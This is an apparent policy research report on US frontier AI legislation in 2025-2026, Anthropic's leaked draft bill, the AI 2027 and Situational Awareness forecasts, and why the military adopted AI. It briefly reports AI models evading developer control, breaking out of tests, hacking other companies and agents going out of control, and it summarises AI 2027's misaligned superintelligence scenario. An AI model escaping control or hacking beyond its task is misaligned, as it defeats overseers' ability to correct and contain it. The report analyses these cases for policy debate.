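Much of the industry has worked harder to remove state rules than to obtain them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 in July. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. Neither step cancelled a state law, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to cancel one (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

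Pressure from the White House may have stopped a frontier AI bill in Utah, which Republican legislator Doug Fiefia had proposed with the same $500 million threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House told the majority leader in a letter that the administration was "categorically opposed" to it. Four months later, Fiefia won almost 70% of the vote in a Republican primary against a sitting senator.

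The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that a single national AI rulebook would save money. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate is weak evidence of what frontier safety laws in particular would cost, since the more than 1,100 AI bills that states introduced in 2025 covered many subjects.

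The idea returned in a more moderate form in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that combined federal safety rules with a three-year override of state laws on AI development (Roll Call, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, supported the safety rules. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought the override made the draft "net-negative as written". 203 state legislators from 42 states also objected.

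Anthropic took a position close to Bullock's. It told Congress that month not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

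### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately to congressional offices. It required safety frameworks, public reports on new models, protection for whistleblowers and regular outside evaluations. It also overrode state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting, much as FRONTIER did.

Safety advocates objected most to the draft bill's limits on stopping a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge that the model posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the danger also had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control, and no other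 federal agency could halt a model on its own.

Anthropic took the figures from California law, which uses them to define the disasters a developer must plan for. Using them instead to decide when a government may intervene is a much more demanding test, which the 2026 breach of Hugging Face would not have met.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill required a judge to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047, noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the bill would make it harder than it is under existing law to get a court order against a dangerous model. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for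 them later.

Bullock was less critical of the draft. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes him calling it a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and more than other frontier companies had offered, though weaker than FRONTIER in important ways. He also suggested that Anthropic might have had a motive other than profit. After its dispute with the Pentagon, it had good reason to worry that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse an emergency power to shut down models. That fear is reasonable, but it does not explain why the draft also restricted the states.

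Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, partly retreated within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces his statement. Cimino promised to revise the override clause so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He kept the override itself and defended the requirement to go to court, but conceded that the bar should not be so high that nobody could use the power. He also pointed to provisions that went further than earlier proposals, including one that let a court halt a company's internal use of a model.

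The draft is the best document so far for judging what a company that warns about AI asks for in private. Anthropic asked for real duties and for protection from stronger ones, so both its defenders and its critics can cite the draft. The episode also suggests that Anthropic's influence on policy was limited. The company had enough access to put a complete bill in front of congressional offices, but FRONTIER's leading sponsor, Trahan, moved away from its request on the override. On 19 November, a month after the leak, she announced that she would rewrite the override as a floor, which would let stronger state laws stand.

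### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, three major proposals on frontier AI were before Congress, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

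- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

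MONITOR revives the idea of licensing, which Altman proposed in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025. Whether licences would protect the companies that already hold them from competition depends on details such as how much an application costs, how large a company must be to need a licence, and whether models already on sale must pass the same tests.

The companies' leaders signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they have left open how much binding oversight they would accept. Amodei has said the most about this. On 30 November he published an outline that went well beyond Anthropic's October draft. Its proposals, listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), include evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access" and a possible wait of 60 to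 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. The outline resembles SAFE in several respects. Representative Greg Casar replied that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban it.

### Did advocates cause these laws?

The strongest evidence that advocates mattered is the text of the laws. All three state laws concern rare disasters such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape control. These subjects dominated safety advocacy for years, while most state AI bills dealt with deepfakes, discrimination or children. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047 and helped write or amend its successors, and the wording then spread. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California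 and New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the June federal draft also borrowed many of the states' safety provisions. States would probably still have regulated AI without the advocates, but they seem unlikely to have written these particular laws.

The timing also supports crediting advocates for the earlier bills. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and California and New York enacted their laws in 2025, so the incidents that alarmed politicians in 2026 cannot explain these bills.

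The causes are harder to separate for Illinois and Congress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public, and Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate afterwards. MultiState writes that the AI safety community had seemed ready to take a year off from big political battles. Then Illinois passed the audit requirement that advocates had failed to win twice before. Their arguments had barely changed, so something else probably helped, and OpenAI's support for the bill and Mythos are the obvious candidates. But Mythos was not purely an outside event, because legislators knew how dangerous it was largely from Anthropic's warnings.

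Sponsors usually mention both warnings and incidents. Didech cited an attack on a water utility, a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired, and Mythos. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer referred to "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts", while Jacobs described models that break out of tests and hack other companies. Politicians choose reasons that sound good in public, so such statements are imperfect evidence of their motives. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) is more revealing. Schiff wrote that he had been hearing about an existential threat to humankind "for years", but he introduced MONITOR only after a summer in which AI agents had gone out of control and an election that his party had won. The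 earlier warnings may have prepared him to see the incidents as serious, but they had not been enough by themselves.

The timing of a bill can also make an incident look more important than it was. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI, but they had probably written most of it before they heard about the breach. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems that companies offer to others.

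Child safety helps to explain why legislators wanted to regulate AI, and both Fiefia's bill in Utah and the bill Anthropic first backed in Illinois covered both child safety and catastrophic risk. But it cannot explain the content of the three state laws, which MultiState describes as narrowly focused on the most severe harms. Public opinion is a similarly limited explanation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but a politician could satisfy many of those voters by blocking a data centre, without passing any law about dangerous models.

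## Short-timeline forecasts and their use by officials

The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois set thresholds for computing power and revenue, but don't give a date by which AGI is expected. Dates matter more to people who give short-timeline warnings, because a government that expects AGI in two years may decide it has no time for ordinary lawmaking. The two most discussed forecasts of this kind are Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025). Arguments about them often fail to separate whether the forecasts were accurate, whether officials believed them, and whether acting on them was wise.

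### *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI until the company fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He says he had only shown a planning document to three outside researchers, and was really fired for a memo criticising OpenAI's security. Two months after his firing, he published a 165-page essay online. According to Kannegieter (2024), its central claim is that AGI could arrive as early as 2027, though Kannegieter thought the essay's assumptions needed more scrutiny.

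In the chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted roughly this sequence:

- By 2025 or 2026, AI brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving.
- Around 2026 or 2027, officials become frightened, perhaps after an AI hacks critical systems by itself.
- By 2027 or 2028, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

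He wrote that his main claim was a prediction, but he also called this government project the only sane option. He argued that start-ups could not keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that no chief executive should control such a powerful weapon. He thought regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but would be too slow in a year when the situation changed every week. He also thought a clear American lead over China would leave time to solve safety problems.

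*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique from July 2024, answers that describing a race for national survival can help to cause one, because officials who expect such a race will start it. But in the precedents Aschenbrenner cites, the atomic bomb and Covid, he says the government ignored early alarms and acted only once the threat was obvious. If governments usually behave like that, his essay would have had little effect on whether the project happened, though it might affect what kind of project officials chose.

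He also stood to gain if people believed him. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, Goldman (2025) reports that he launched a hedge fund alongside the essay. The fund bets on companies likely to profit from AI and had grown to more than $1.5 billion. Some safety researchers thought he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. Others agreed with most of his predictions and were glad that more people heard them.

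### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a story about an invented company, OpenBrain. In 2025 the company sells AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 AI is making OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster, and in mid-2026 China begins to nationalise its own AI research. By mid-2027 AI has made OpenBrain's research ten times faster, and by the end of that year a superintelligence exists that does not share its makers' goals. The story has two endings. In one the race continues, and in the other OpenBrain slows down.

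The team wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they hoped the events it described would not happen. They made their main request to governments 15 months later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the plan, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a team member, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. Scott Alexander, another co-author, calls the plan a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* to make clear that it is not another forecast.

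Aschenbrenner expected AGI at about the same time as Kokotajlo's team, but he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, while they wanted it to make a deal with China. An official who accepts their timeline still has to choose between these policies.

### Readers in government

Policymakers and national security officials passed *Situational Awareness* around, according to Goldman, and President Trump's daughter Ivanka praised it on social media. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, told Goldman he had thought some general would read it and say, "This requires action." *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a national security report, cites the essay together with Ivanka Trump's post and the 2024 annual report in which a congressional commission with only advisory powers recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. The citations show that people writing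 for officials connected the essay with the commission's proposal, but not that the commission got the idea from Aschenbrenner.

The most senior known reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President Vance. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat 2025), on 15 May 2025. Later that month Vance told Douthat that he had read the forecast, in which a race ends in disaster. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

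It is difficult to trace any decision to Vance's reading of *AI 2027*. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan two months after the interview, but Trump and Vance had both set out the plan's direction by February, before the forecast came out. The forecast may have given Vance a more vivid picture of the race, but it cannot have set the plan's direction.

The project Aschenbrenner predicted has not happened either, although his deadline is still more than a year away. The government did become more involved with frontier models in 2026, as he predicted. AllMind's *How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House*, a summary of an article in The Verge, attributes the move towards testing models before release to worries about Anthropic's Mythos model, AI rules in other countries and threats to data centres. Mythos already existed, so officials did not need to believe any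 forecast to respond to it.

Officials can also believe that superintelligence is coming without wanting laws to prepare for it. Dean Ball, who worked on the Action Plan in the White House, told interviewer Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive within 20 years, but he thinks a democratic government is supposed to react to events instead of anticipating them. Persuading someone like Ball that AGI will arrive sooner might not change which laws he supports.

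### Advocates' plans under short timelines

Short timelines have had a clearer effect on the people who believe in them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that he and the company would be "more forthright" in 2025 about how fast AI is advancing. He told Politico that systems able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Willison, a software developer, quoted the interview on his blog. He tends to ignore such statements from labs that are raising money and lobbying, but he took Clark more seriously because Clark has long written a newsletter.

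In an issue of that newsletter from March 2025, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, explained why his beliefs made policy difficult. Until then he had recommended only what he called "no regret" measures, which would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2030 or 2040. They included building up independent testing organisations, monitoring AI's effects on the economy, and investing in chip factories and electricity. If powerful AI came by 2027, he wrote, these would almost certainly not be enough. But he worried that each of the stronger measures would do harm if it came later:

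- Extreme security at AI labs would slow research and make life miserable for staff, who might then abandon it.
- Compulsory testing before release would be costly and could provoke a backlash like the one against California's SB 1047.
- Dramatic demonstrations of misuse could make him look like Chicken Little if the danger did not appear, and could also give somebody the idea.

Some safety advocates took this as an excuse for opposing regulation, and Anthropic would have borne much of the cost of the first two measures. But Clark was asking whether his usual recommendations were too weak, and he left the question open. The waiting period for powerful new models that Amodei proposed in November 2026 is at least as drastic as anything on Clark's list.

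Short timelines also make it more attractive to work inside an AI company, since a new agency or treaty may take longer to set up than the time left in the forecast. One commenter in a discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong objected that Anthropic and others had used this reasoning to justify reaching the forefront of AI development, and had then pushed it forward. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, the harm from this strategy is hard to repair, because nobody can undo the progress. National security arguments are similarly attractive because national security agencies already have money and authority. Anthropic relied on such arguments in its 2025 advice to the White House.

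However, advocates still seek government action and treaties. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers at a private summit on existential risk answered a survey. Their median estimate for when AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving was 2033, and they took AGI to mean AI able to automate over 90% of jobs. Only 22% gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Asked to choose up to three fields that most needed more resources, they most often chose public advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14 fields, with 15% choosing it.

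These answers show what respondents thought the field lacked, so they fit the view that too many people had already gone into technical work or jobs at AI companies. One respondent said that most AI safety fellowships function as internship programmes for the labs. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more spending on preventing a takeover by AI that does not share human goals, while those who expected it later tended to want less. The survey can't show that the expected dates caused this difference, since people who are more afraid of AI may both expect AGI sooner and want more of this spending. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and some attendees read the organisers' recommended memos before answering.

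### How the forecasts changed

Kokotajlo's team has revised its dates several times. It uses two milestones. The first is an automated coder, which is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A company with a superhuman AI researcher, the later milestone, would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

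| Published | Forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Automated coding, then superintelligence, in *AI 2027* | 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder, in the team's new model | May 2031 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028, moved from late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo's median | Before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, whole team | Probably 2027 |

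The December dates got worldwide attention. Isshiki told Japanese readers in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る* that the forecast had moved about four years later, and HotNews.ro reported in Romanian, in the headline of *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, that the expert had changed his mind. Kokotajlo's own median was earlier than the model's, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved it earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

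The November revision was the most dramatic. The testing group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their new date depends heavily on METR's rough estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

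### How accurate they were

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts. They found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on a test of fixing real software faults by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above their prediction of $18 billion. The 65% figure depended on the method, since averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75% even before the revision. They graded too early to assess their prediction about China nationalising its AI research.

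In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared a wider group of forecasters and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most over the previous 18 months. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

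Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was quite possible, so the result supports his earlier view, though he also lists his mistakes. For example, he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. His title is a little too sweeping for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey from that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on a hacking test, where the median forecast was 62% and the best score was 82%. Forecasters fell further behind in 2026. In a survey that ran until 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, and Anthropic's Mythos had already reached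 3.1 hours by 8 May.

By these measures, test scores and revenue, the people who gave short-timeline warnings were more accurate than most of their critics. But these measures are weak evidence about extinction or how quickly AI changes daily life. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that the forecasts of rapid improvement were right, then asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd also sees no large effect on employment or GDP yet, as he and most other forecasters had expected.

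### Whether missed dates cost credibility

Marcus quotes Mock's claim that the forecasts of people who fear AI have been wrong "nearly without exception". Neither of the two famous forecasts has missed its date for AGI, because 2027 has not begun. Marcus has also underestimated AI progress. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted AI's rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Other warnings are too vague to score. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who gave humanity "a year or two" to decide whether to replace itself with machines, but no test could show when that time was up.

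The best example of a missed date is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would replace radiologists within five years. AI did not replace them, and Hinton now says he misunderstood their work and failed to see that cheaper scans would lead to more scans. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) uses his mistake to argue against regulating AI, which shows that opponents do exploit missed dates. But the article also rejects regulation on principle, so its author would probably have opposed new rules anyway.

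Hinton's five-year prediction about radiologists expired in 2021. Two years later, Representative Don Beyer cited Hinton's fears as a reason to take extinction seriously. Beyer may never have heard of the prediction, but that also suggests that a missed date damages a forecaster's credibility less than critics think, because few people keep track. The reports of Kokotajlo's retreat in January 2026 do not seem to have done lasting harm either, since Axios previewed his team's new plan in July.

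These cases are weak evidence. A proper test would require an experiment, such as telling randomly chosen congressional aides about a forecaster's missed date before showing them a new warning from the same person. Menon and Zhang's experiment varied how near a predicted date was, but not whether the forecaster had been wrong before. The risk to credibility will be greater after 2027, because *AI 2027* has its date in its title.

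### Deciding without a reliable date

A forecast can justify action even if it is unlikely to come true. Suppose a measure brings a benefit B if powerful AI arrives soon and does harm H if it doesn't, and let p be the probability that it arrives soon. The measure is worth taking if pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently if p > H/(B + H). For example, if the benefit of compulsory testing were nine times the harm, any probability above 10% would justify it. H should include any damage to the credibility of later warnings.

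The calculation is less helpful for Aschenbrenner's government project. If the project sped up a race with China, it could do harm even if AGI came exactly when he predicted, and B would be negative. A more accurate date would not show whether the project would have this effect. The formula also does not show whether other countries would join a pause.

Officials who set policy by the latest median would also have to keep changing it. The team's published dates moved from 2027 to 2031 and back to 2027 in less than two years, about as long as a legislature may take to pass a bill. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2195. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should plan for the whole range of possible dates instead of picking a side. Lawmakers can do this by tying a strict duty to a model's capabilities.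 The duty would then take effect early if AI advances quickly and late if it does not, provided that somebody tests the models in time.

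## Reasons for military and intelligence adoption

Armed forces buy AI without waiting for forecasters to agree. Mock and Marcus claim that the warnings led American officials to buy it sooner. Officials usually have to write down why they want a new technology, and many of their memos are public, so researchers can check which reasons were new after the 2023 warnings.

### Programmes older than ChatGPT

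In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven to find objects in drone video with machine learning. The military had millions of hours of video and too few people to watch it. According to the Department of Defense, the team began with 38 classes of objects that analysts needed to spot, especially in the fight against Islamic State. The team had only six members at first, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that its tools were soon in use against Islamic State and that military intelligence users praised them.

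Work gave a wider reason in his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wrote that the military needed AI "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors" and had to "move much faster". People had already warned that AI could cause human extinction, but few officials had heard such a warning. In July 2017, three months after Work signed the memo, Elon Musk told a meeting of state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation.

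The Pentagon adopted rules for autonomous weapons in 2012. In February 2019, a day after President Trump ordered a national effort on AI, it launched a department-wide AI plan, which it announced in *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019).

Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, Work was his deputy, and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were members. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and it urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready by 2025". Technology executives thus had an official role in military AI policy two years before the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction.

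Fear of rivals and impatience with slow procurement appeared in official documents well before ChatGPT, so it is hard to argue that the warnings created the Pentagon's interest in AI. They might still have led it to adopt AI faster, but this is hard to judge from its earlier record. Maven's first software identified objects in video, and the Pentagon could not show urgency about buying general-purpose models before any were for sale.

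### Biden's memorandum

Concern about dangerous AI helped to produce the first presidential strategy for AI in national security, which pressed the armed forces to use more AI. Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made developers report their safety tests, also told officials to write what became the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The connection is loose, though, because Biden could have asked for the memorandum without an executive order.

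Biden wrote that if the government did not adopt AI with "responsible speed", it risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". He thought nobody could predict the technology with certainty but saw "little sign" that progress would slow. The White House's press summary, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), gave the basic premise that advances in frontier AI would affect national security "in the near future". Biden also wanted voluntary tests of new models for dangers including "system autonomy", which safety researchers had drawn attention to for years, but he did not give that danger as a reason to adopt AI.

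His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking to officers at the National War College in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). Sullivan described two groups of experts. One expected AI to keep improving exponentially, with enormous consequences possible before 2030. The other expected a plateau, after which the hard part would be applying the AI that already existed. Sullivan said he had to prepare for both. He argued that the United States had to deploy AI faster than its rivals, warning that it could have the best team but lose "because we didn't put it on the field". He discussed China at some length, and The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge* also described the aim as an advantage over China and other nations.

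In the summer of 2025, after leaving office, Sullivan said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he had treated the arrival of transformative AI within a couple of years as "a distinct possibility" and that officials had to make policy on that basis. Demonstrations of language models had impressed him early in the job. He had since read *AI 2027*, shared it widely and called people to ask whether it was right.

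This is the best evidence for Marcus's version of the adoption claim, in which short timelines caused the damage. Sullivan, who presented the memorandum, took such timelines seriously and wanted the armed forces to move faster. But his argument for speed does not depend on short timelines. If AI had reached a plateau, the country that applied it best would gain the most, so the sceptics' forecast supports fast deployment at least as well. Sullivan also said that he took extinction and similar questions seriously but found them "too imponderable" to concentrate on. He had asked a wide range of people, including investors, academics and the heads of all the frontier labs, and some of them were both warning about AI and selling it, so it is impossible to say how much of his view came from the warnings.

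Sullivan's speech suggests another way safety work could speed up adoption. He argued that officials who doubt a system's reliability will hesitate to use it, and that safety standards had let early railways run faster. If he is right, a safety institute that tests models also makes generals more comfortable with them. He gave no example of a military unit that had adopted AI because of such tests, but the mechanism is plausible. Neither critics nor defenders of the warnings discuss it much.

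### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Four weeks after the memorandum, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

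The commission would not have made this recommendation if it thought AGI was science fiction, so the people who had spent years talking about AGI probably helped set the agenda. They included enthusiasts and company leaders as well as people who feared it. The recommendation contains no date for AGI and no mention of extinction. It mentions China because Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with that country, so the commission could be expected to mention the rivalry in any recommendation.

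Congress has not set up the programme, so the proposal is evidence of how some advisers thought but does little to explain why the armed forces adopted AI as fast as they did.

### Contracts and a race without a named rival

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Breaking Defense 2025). Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office wanted the companies to develop AI agents for a range of military tasks (CDAO 2025). The office's head, Doug Matty, said AI helped to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". The office also mentioned the government's buying power and its policy of trying commercial products first.

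The office's announcement gives the critics some support by praising frontier companies for work on "both the potential benefits and risks" of their technology. This suggests that a reputation for worrying about risk did not hurt a supplier. That reputation can't have mattered much, though, because xAI, which few people associated with caution, got the same contract ceiling as Anthropic.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went much further and ordered an "AI-first" force in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and named seven projects, one of which was to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh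 the risks of imperfect alignment".

If Hegseth meant alignment in the AI researchers' sense, he had adopted the safety movement's vocabulary but rejected its advice. He may have meant only that offices should not wait until they all agree. In either case, he justified the rush by how quickly commercial models were improving. He expected AI to change military affairs "over the next decade" and was not acting on a forecast of imminent AGI.

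On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's instructions with his own in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He called AI one of the most transformative technologies in the history of national security and complained that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with bureaucracy and created "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He gave agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so they could bring in the best models from several suppliers. An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), gave "surging demand" as another reason.

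Observers disagreed about whether the memorandum was cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw it as part of a turn towards closer government supervision, while EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected that its promises to protect civil liberties were lip service. Both views had some basis, since Trump ordered more research into making AI reliable and controllable but, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, also revoked some of Biden's restrictions.

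The table shows the reasons that officials or commissioners gave for each decision.

| Decision | Advanced AI soon | China | Battlefield results | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Effects "in the near future" | "Strategic competitors"; Sullivan named China | No | Sullivan mentioned savings from shared computers |
| US-China commission, November 2024 | AGI as the goal, no date | Yes | No | No |
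| Frontier AI contracts, July 2025 | No | "Adversaries" | General claim that AI helps troops | Government buying power |
| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | Models improving fast; change "over the next decade" | "Adversaries" | Past combat data as an advantage | Efficiency, in passing |
| Trump's memorandum, June 2026 | "Transformative", no date | "Competitors" | No | No |

Officials cited rivals in every row of the table, as Work did in his 2017 memo. None of them gave extinction as a reason to buy AI or gave a year for AGI. More surprisingly, they wrote mostly about what AI would do and relied little on results. Maven had been in use for years, so they could have cited targets found or hours saved.

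The adoption claim could still be partly right, because the documents rely on expectations about the future, and officials got those expectations from somebody. The documents do not name the source, and they were written for publication. Biden's memorandum and Hegseth's strategy both had classified annexes, and Trump ordered one for his, so officials may have been more specific about China or AGI in private.

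### Safety researchers who asked for faster adoption

A few people who feared AI also argued openly that the government should adopt it sooner. Vaintrob (2025) made this argument in *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. The argument is the most direct link between short timelines and government adoption, because one of its premises is that AI will progress quickly.

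Vaintrob thought the American government was falling behind private companies. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and she expected the gap to widen, since an organisation that uses AI well earns money and experience that help it use the next model. She gave three reasons to close it:

- Officials without good AI tools might be too slow to deal with dangers that AI itself creates, such as models that escape human control.
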